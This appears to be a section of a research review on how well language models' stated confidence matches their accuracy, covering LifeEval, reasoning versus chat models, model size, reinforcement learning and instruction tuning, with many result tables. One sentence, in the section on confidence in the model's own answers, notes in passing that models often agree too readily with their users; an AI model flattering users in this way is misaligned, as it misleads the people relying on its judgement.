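Calibration error usually falls as models improve, but it can fall without any improvement in self-assessment. If a model gives 90% confidence on every answer, its overconfidence gap falls from 0.30 to zero as its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Comparisons are therefore most informative when the models do equally well at the task, or when the comparison includes a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

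### LifeEval: similar scores, very different calibration

Michael and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Southern California, devised LifeEval, a test on which nearly all models do equally well. It was part of a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to a plan of analysis in advance. Each of the 808 questions gives an American's sex and the age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

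The questions describe no real person, so the true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age $i$, these give the probability $q_i$ that someone who has reached that age dies before the next birthday. For a person who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess $k$ is right to within $r$ years is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

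The product is the chance of surviving to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. In an invented example, a man of 90 has yearly chances of dying of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 at ages 90, 91 and 92. A guess that he will die at 91, with a margin of one year, has a probability of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.19, or about 43%, of being right. This is both the guess's accuracy score and the confidence a well-calibrated model would give. The best possible guesses would average 56.8% accuracy over the whole test.

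| Model | Type | Mean score | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
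| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, but their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.025 to 0.267, so differences in skill at guessing lifespans can't explain the spread. All five models that the study classed as reasoning models had a lower ECE than all six chat models. The average was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

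### The hard-easy effect

The models were overconfident on the hardest LifeEval questions and underconfident on the easiest. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any bias towards optimism, because confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

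The last column of the table shows how strong the effect was in each model. Michael and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as one minus the probability of the best possible guess, and fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. A model with near-optimal guesses and constant confidence would have a slope of 1, because each point of difficulty would lower its accuracy by a point and leave its confidence unchanged. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy as questions get harder. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, so its confidence of about 80% barely changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.053. The reasoning models thus had a better average level of confidence and also adjusted their confidence to the question.

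The effect also explains why the same models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. For example, o3 got 98.1% of the science questions right, but its average confidence was only 82.7%.

### Was it the reasoning?

The reasoning and chat models in the LifeEval table differ in release date and developer as well as training. All five reasoning models came out in 2025, but only one of the chat models did (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Both Llama models come from Meta, which has no model in the reasoning group. DeepSeek's two models are a closer comparison because they were released within weeks of each other. ECE was 0.124 for V3, the chat model, and 0.031 for R1, the reasoning model.

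Some models had also memorised values from the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check each reply for these values. It found strong evidence of them in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. Memorisation can't explain Claude Sonnet 3.7's result, because its ECE was still 0.037 on the 692 questions where its replies showed no sign of the tables. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.084 on a similar set.

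The Claude Sonnet models, however, were probably not reasoning at length. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 95% right. The two Claude Sonnet models got 42% and 45%, close to most of the chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classed as a chat model, got 97%. Regrouping the models by these scores gives an average ECE on LifeEval of 0.046 for the four that got at least 95% and 0.129 for the other seven. The difference is still large, but three of those four had often drawn on memorised tables. The LifeEval results show that equally able models can differ greatly in calibration, but not that reasoning causes the difference.

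The advantage also varied across the study's other question sets. Average ECE on the logic puzzles was 0.19 for the reasoning group and 0.40 for the chat group, but on science trivia the averages were 0.06 and 0.07. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst of all 11 models at judging ready-made answers. About half of those answers were false, but its average confidence in them was 95.7%.

### Size within one family

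Comparing models within one family removes the differences between companies. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) used three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta had trained separately on the same text. These 2023 models are outdated, but few newer families offer such a clean comparison. The researchers trained each model further on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They then asked each model for an answer with a percentage.

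| Model | Inference: accuracy | Inference: stated confidence | Paraphrase: accuracy | Paraphrase: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.5% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.1% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 93.8% |

The two smaller models gave a confidence of about 99% almost every time and were overconfident by 10 to 14 percentage points. The largest model's confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy on both tasks. It also used a wider range of values, but Rai and colleagues don't report whether it gave lower values for its wrong answers.

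Measuring confidence by token probability gave different results. On the inference task, all three models were underconfident, and the largest was the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.110 against 0.013 for the smallest. On the paraphrase task, the largest was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.005, and the smaller two were slightly overconfident. The direction of the error therefore depended on the task, and a larger model could be better calibrated on one measure of confidence and worse on the other.

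### Saturation in small models

Several studies have found that some small models report nearly the same high confidence every time, which is known as saturation. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a preregistered test of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, most of them from 2024. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies gave a confidence of 95% or more, although the models got only about 59% to 76% of the questions right. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. All seven models failed the test, including a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

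All seven models failed Cacioli's validity screen, a version of the one described in the previous section. This result is less informative than the raw numbers, because the screen divides confidence at 50% and rejects a model if more than 95% of its replies fall on one side. A model that gave every answer either 60% or 95% confidence would therefore fail, even if those two values separated its errors from its correct answers well. The AUROC figures, which do not depend on this cut-off, show that the models' confidence carried a little information. The study also used a single short prompt and always took the model's most probable reply. A fuller prompt might have produced more varied numbers.

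Training can reduce saturation in a small model. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, started with Gemma 3 4B, which gave top confidence on 97.7% of answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and Cacioli trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The preregistered version used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. In an exploratory second attempt that included the other questions, AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. However, the model then gave almost only two confidence values, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

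### Does confidence improve with size, or only accuracy?

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found the pattern described at the start of this section in several families of small models. Accuracy rose with size in every family and ECE fell. The median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed.

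When accuracy stops rising, so does the benefit. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives results on mathematics for three sizes of Qwen3 before any further training:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.268 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.640 |

From 4B to 8B, only accuracy improved, and only slightly. The smallest model had the best discrimination. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and it rose with size from about 80% to 91%.

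Larger models judged themselves better in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, a study of automated marking by Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026). Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters decided whether students' science answers met a marking criterion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Average ECE was 0.197 for the three models of up to 20 billion parameters and 0.142 for the four of 70 billion or more. The researchers conclude that scale raises accuracy more than calibration. This fits the results for token probabilities, whose ECE got worse with size on two of the three datasets, but it understates the improvement in stated confidence. Accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, which alone would have lowered ECE by roughly 0.03, but ECE fell by 0.055. AUROC also rose, from about 0.58 to 0.63.

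The gain varied a lot by dataset. On short science answers, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.121, and the share of marks that a school could accept automatically with at most 10% errors rose from 9% to 31%. On long chemistry answers, ECE fell only from 0.162 to 0.150, and that share stayed below 4%.

The effect of size also varies by model family. On one task in Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test, the gap between the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers grew with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from 17 points for the nano model to 28 for the full one. It stayed at 17 to 18 points in the Gemma family from 1B to 27B. In the Qwen family it shrank from 30 points at 80B to 11 at 480B, though the 480B model also differs in being a coding specialist. Larger models therefore don't always tell their right answers from their wrong ones better, despite their advantage on *ConfidenceBench*, much of which came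 from accuracy.

### Training a model to reason

The best evidence on reasoning comes from models that share a starting point. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its written reasoning. It also included distilled models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The table shows the 32B versions and DeepSeek's own pair on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

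| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
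| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

On mathematics, both forms of training improved self-assessment, and higher accuracy can't fully explain the improvement. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer problems correctly than the distilled one, but had a lower ECE and a much higher AUROC. A likely reason for the improvement is that a long solution can give the model evidence of an error, such as failing to reach a clear result or reaching two different ones.

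On SimpleQA, AUROC hardly changed. A model can either recall a fact or not, and writing more about it seems to add little evidence. The reasoning versions also declined far fewer questions. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the instruction-tuned 32B model left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 76 for the distilled version and 63 for the one with reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only from attempted questions, and the reasoning models attempted many that the instruction-tuned model had declined, so the factual ECE figures aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's factual ECE improved, so the harm isn't universal.

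Reinforcement learning can improve a model's discrimination without changing its average confidence much. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on mathematics from 0.440 to 0.717, lowered its ECE from 0.474 to 0.174 and raised its AUROC from 0.640 to 0.820. Adding accuracy to ECE, as before, suggests that average confidence only fell from about 91% to 89%. Most of the fall in ECE therefore came from higher accuracy, but the rise in AUROC means that the model's confidence also became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

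### Why high confidence survives training

Even reasoning models that developers train specifically to be calibrated can stay close to their old numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B in September 2026. All three put fewer than 5% of their replies below 50% confidence, and their wrong answers also clustered at high values. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

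$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier penalty, so the best policy is to state the true probability of being right. During training ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise.

The explanation lies in how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from replies that it actually produces. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it states the confidence value $c_i$, and let $\eta_i$ be the internal score that sets this probability. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for that score is

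$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the values the model might state. If the model says 30% only once in 100 replies, the signal in favour of 30% is multiplied by 0.01, however much better that value would be. Training then mostly moves probability between the few high values the model already uses. This can correct the average without separating right answers from wrong ones. When the trained model moved from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%.

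*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* used the same type of reward on the same model and did find a higher AUROC after training, 0.837. This is only slightly above the 0.820 from GRPO, which usually rewards only correct answers. The two papers' results therefore differ less than they seem to, because the penalty on confidence added little discrimination in either. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale, which lowered calibration error and improved discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. This supports their explanation.

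Training models to reason also makes them express doubt more often, according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which examined 15,282 pieces of written reasoning from 15 models. These doubts are a poor guide to the models' errors, because they often had no relation, or a negative one, to whether the answer was right.

### More thinking on the same question

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. They found that the effect of more reasoning on calibration depended on whether it also produced better answers. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and ECE increased.

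On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, accuracy is zero, so ECE is the average confidence in a wrong answer. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Reasoning longer toward a wrong answer apparently made o3-mini more confident in it. But the paper's summary that reasoning models become more overconfident as they think more needs qualifying, because average calibration over all the tests improved with effort. GPT-5 did not improve on *ConfidenceBench* when its effort was raised above standard.

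Asking models to review their reasoning also had mixed effects. Mei and colleagues gave the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for flaws before stating a confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and their successors may respond differently.

### Models released since mid-2026

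Newer and far more capable models can still be badly overconfident. In September 2026, Sánchez tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but its accuracy was 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and got 89.4% right. Its confidence also somewhat tracked its accuracy, as it was right on 95% of answers when it gave 90% or more and on 65% when it gave between 80% and 89%.

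A second test in the same paper suggests that part of Fable 5's good calibration was luck. Both models got 97.1% right on an easy chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was again 98%, which almost matched its accuracy. Fable 5's was 89%, slightly lower than on the harder documents. Neither model's average confidence rose on the easier test.

Sánchez works for a company that is developing this kind of audit, and the sample is small. The automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of their format, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Sánchez found that the models were at least 80% confident in 72% of the answers marked wrong in a harder version of the document test, but this share fell to about half when the marking was provisionally corrected.

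Research mathematics gives a more extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or that someone had already solved. The model had settled 9 of the remaining 87 (10.3%), all with computer-checked proofs, compared with an average forecast of 61.7%.

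| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a forecast of 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were useful for deciding which problems to try first. The AUROC estimate is based on only nine successes, some of which used closely related arguments.

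The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they underestimate, even if their estimates are right on average over all problems. The model also made its forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas stated confidence normally concerns an answer already given. A model might be much better at judging a finished proof than at predicting whether it will find one.

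### What size, date and reasoning predict

Within a family, larger models tend to have a lower ECE, mainly because they are more accurate. Size doesn't reliably predict discrimination, which rose with size in the marking study, fell with size among the small Qwen3 models, and went in different directions in the keep-or-withdraw test. Replacing a model with a smaller one from the same family will probably increase overconfidence, especially below about 10 billion parameters.

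Release date is an even weaker predictor of how well a model judges itself. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded Claude Sonnet 3.7 but had a higher ECE on LifeEval, and on the ready-made answers its ECE was 0.45, compared with 0.08 for Sonnet 3.7. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models on *ConfidenceBench* and came last. Newer models get more questions right, which lowers ECE on any fixed test, but people also give them harder work, where answers given with the same high confidence are wrong more often.

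Reasoning training predicts accurate self-assessment better than a model's size or release date does, for problems that a model can work through in steps. On these problems, it improved both calibration and discrimination in models with the same starting point. It doesn't reliably help with factual recall, and it can make a model less willing to say that it doesn't know. The controlled comparisons mostly involve open models from 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the benefit extends to the largest current systems.

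## What does instruction tuning do to stated confidence?

Instruction tuning usually raises a model's stated confidence, often by far more than it raises accuracy. Whether calibration gets worse depends on how confident the base model was. If a base model states 50% confidence and is right 80% of the time, a tuned version that states 90% with the same accuracy is better calibrated. The harm from tuning is therefore clearer for token probabilities, which tend to be well calibrated in base models, than for the confidence figures that models write in their answers.

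### How training could raise confidence

Many developers train language models on human preferences using a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. People's choices also went against expressions of doubt, but they did not favor expressions of certainty. Training on such scores teaches a model to leave out expressions of doubt.

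Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same kind of bias for numerical confidence scores. They made two copies of each reply and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the reply.

A second explanation concerns token probabilities. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one reply to another. A model that matched their preferences would produce the preferred reply 70% of the time when choosing between the two, but preference training tends to push this share much higher. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and write it as

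$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the preference-trained models in the study was between 0.142 and 0.201. Further training on questions and answers from the subject, with a penalty for miscalibration in some cases, lowered it to between 0.024 and 0.065.

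Human preferences can't be the only reason a model's probabilities become more concentrated during training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two open model families through their published training stages and found that probabilities became more concentrated at each one. In one family, this included a final stage that rewarded answers for passing an automatic check, without human judgement.

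Preference collapse also doesn't directly explain higher stated confidence, because a model can assign 99% probability to writing "B" and still follow it with "60% sure".

### Changing only the reward

Leng and colleagues tested the reward explanation by training several copies of the same model with different rewards. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned from example conversations but not from preferences. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

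| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| Ordinary reward, with confidence questions in training | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Reward model retrained on confidence scores | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Reward adjusted for confidence | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

With the ordinary reward, ECE fell, mainly because accuracy rose. Across six tests, each with and without written reasoning, Llama's ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons. Most of these results don't fit Leng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse. Mistral 7B fits it better, since its ECE rose on five of the six tests when it answered without reasoning, though by less than 0.02 each time.

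The third row is better evidence for the reward explanation. In this version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could affect the score directly. The ECE of 0.222 is almost equal to the model's error rate of 0.225, which is possible only if the model stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. Its AUROC fell to 0.511, barely above chance.

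The last row removes the bias. The researchers deleted the confidence score from the reply before the reward model saw it, and then calculated the reward as

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score for the reply alone, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence now increases the reward for a reply that scores above average and reduces it for one that scores below. This greatly lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA, but AUROC was no better than before preference training. The reward changed how high the numbers were, without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

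The model was probably overconfident before preference training. Adding accuracy to ECE, as before, suggests an average confidence of about 93%. Much of the rise may therefore come from the earlier training on example conversations. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studied only tuned models and describes comparing all the training stages as a natural next step.

### Six models with and without the chat template

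Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). They tested the base version of each model, and the tuned version with and without the template. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

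| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Verbal grade | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

On every measure, tuning raised the average ECE much more than the template did. For stated percentages, tuning added 0.156 and the template another 0.059. But the effects varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE for stated percentages rose from 0.173 to 0.214 with tuning and then to 0.414 with the template, so the template caused most of the increase. The same was true of Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.348 to 0.649 with tuning, then fell to 0.513 with the template.

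These values are high partly because they cover all four options, so they can't be compared with ECE for chosen answers only. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every option it sees and chooses the right answer 75% of the time. Its ECE is 0.15 if only the chosen answers count, but 0.65 if all four options count, because only a quarter of the options are right.

The researchers took each model's stated confidence from a fixed set of replies. They calculated the probability of each reply, corrected it for how likely that reply was without any question, and chose the reply with the highest corrected score. This avoids unusable replies from base models, but the result may differ from the number a user would see if the model wrote its answer freely.

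### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a tuned model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They put the same answer either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, by an average of 18 percentage points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal grades.

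Crediting the answer to the user lowered the average ECE from 0.608 to 0.429 for stated percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for verbal grades. The ECE of 0.240 is better than the base models' 0.340. The effect on stated percentages varied from 0.347 for Qwen3 30B to 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B, where it was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 11 points more confident in answers presented as its own.

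The result is surprising because language models often agree too readily with their users, which would make them more confident in a user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. But the researchers put all four options into the model's turn, so the models apparently reacted to whose turn the answer was in, whether or not they would have chosen it.

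The two prompts also differed in wording. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and only the second introduced the text as a question with an answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the answer's position.

Part of the improvement in ECE also comes from the scoring. The models' confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but for answers in the model's turn it added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. For answers in the user's message, the range was 135% to 243%. With totals this far above 100%, almost any general reduction in confidence lowers ECE.

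Tests with a single answer per question avoid this problem, and the effect was smaller but still present. For stated percentages, crediting the answer to the user lowered average ECE by 0.080 on school mathematics, 0.063 on TruthfulQA and 0.148 on MMLU questions without options. But presenting an answer as someone else's doesn't guarantee modest confidence, as Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of ready-made answers showed.

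### Thirty models from three families

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered up to 200 questions on each of eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The tuned models' ratings were less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models.

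The prompts may explain part of this difference. Each base model was given two worked examples, with confidence scores of 5 and 6 in one prompt and 4 and 5 in another. Base models continue patterns, so these middling scores may have held their confidence down and made them look better calibrated. The tuned models were given a single example with a score of 2, which could also have lowered their confidence. The study doesn't show which prompt had the stronger effect, so it's uncertain how much of the difference is due to tuning.

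The tuned models' lower accuracy may also contribute to the gap in ECE. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.367 and the base models about 0.41. That is a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points in ordinary accuracy, which could account for up to about a third of the gap.

Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token-probability confidence on the same question (0.135 on average, or about 2% of the variation). The correlation was slightly higher for tuned models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), but this difference could be due to chance.

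The correlation between stated confidence and token probability tended to rise with size in base models, because the smaller ones often gave only 8 or 10 and the larger ones used more of the scale. In tuned models it stayed flat or fell. Larger tuned models had token probabilities closer to 1, so there was little variation for stated confidence to match. A low correlation in a large tuned model can therefore result from this lack of variation as much as from poor stated confidence.

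Tuned models assessed themselves better on trivia questions with free-form answers. Zhang and colleagues asked each question five times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. A model with good self-assessment should be less confident when its answers vary more. This relationship was stronger in the tuned version in nine of ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, and the average correlation was about 0.40 for tuned models and 0.19 for base models. The prompts again complicate the comparison, because their worked examples included random confidence scores, which a base model could easily have imitated.

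### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues also put short remarks before the questions to see whether a user's attitude changed the ratings. Some praised the model's previous answer, some criticised it, and some were nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
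|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.178 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense remarks all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Praise raised confidence the most, and criticism raised it about as much as nonsense did. The models were therefore not simply treating praise or criticism as evidence about their ability. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference.

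This experiment doesn't show that tuning makes a model more sensitive to attitude, because the three models it tested were all base versions, judging by their names. It also compared the ratings with token probabilities, not with the accuracy of the answers, so it doesn't show how much the remarks harmed calibration.

### Higher confidence can mean lower error

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They took each model's highest-likelihood option as its answer, showed it to the model, and asked for the probability that it was correct. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. Each cell of the table gives the base model's result, then the tuned model's.

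| Model and test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.366 → 0.354 |
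| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.591 → 0.470 |

Stated confidence rose after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. The clearest case is Llama on ARC-Easy, where stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The tuned model was overconfident by 8 percentage points, but the base model had been underconfident by 33, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. ECE for stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons, while ECE for token probabilities rose in all nine.

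A lower ECE doesn't mean that the tuned Llama's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones any better. If the model had given 90.4% confidence every time, its ECE would have been 0.082, almost the same as its actual ECE. Proskurina and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The base models' numbers may not have been real estimates either. On MMLU, the base Qwen model's average confidence was only 12 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.408, so it must have been far too confident at some levels and far too unconfident at others. Every reply contained a usable number, but a base model can write a plausible number when asked for a probability without assessing the answer. Comparing base and tuned models on stated confidence therefore partly measures whether the base model did the task at all.

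### Task, measure or training recipe?

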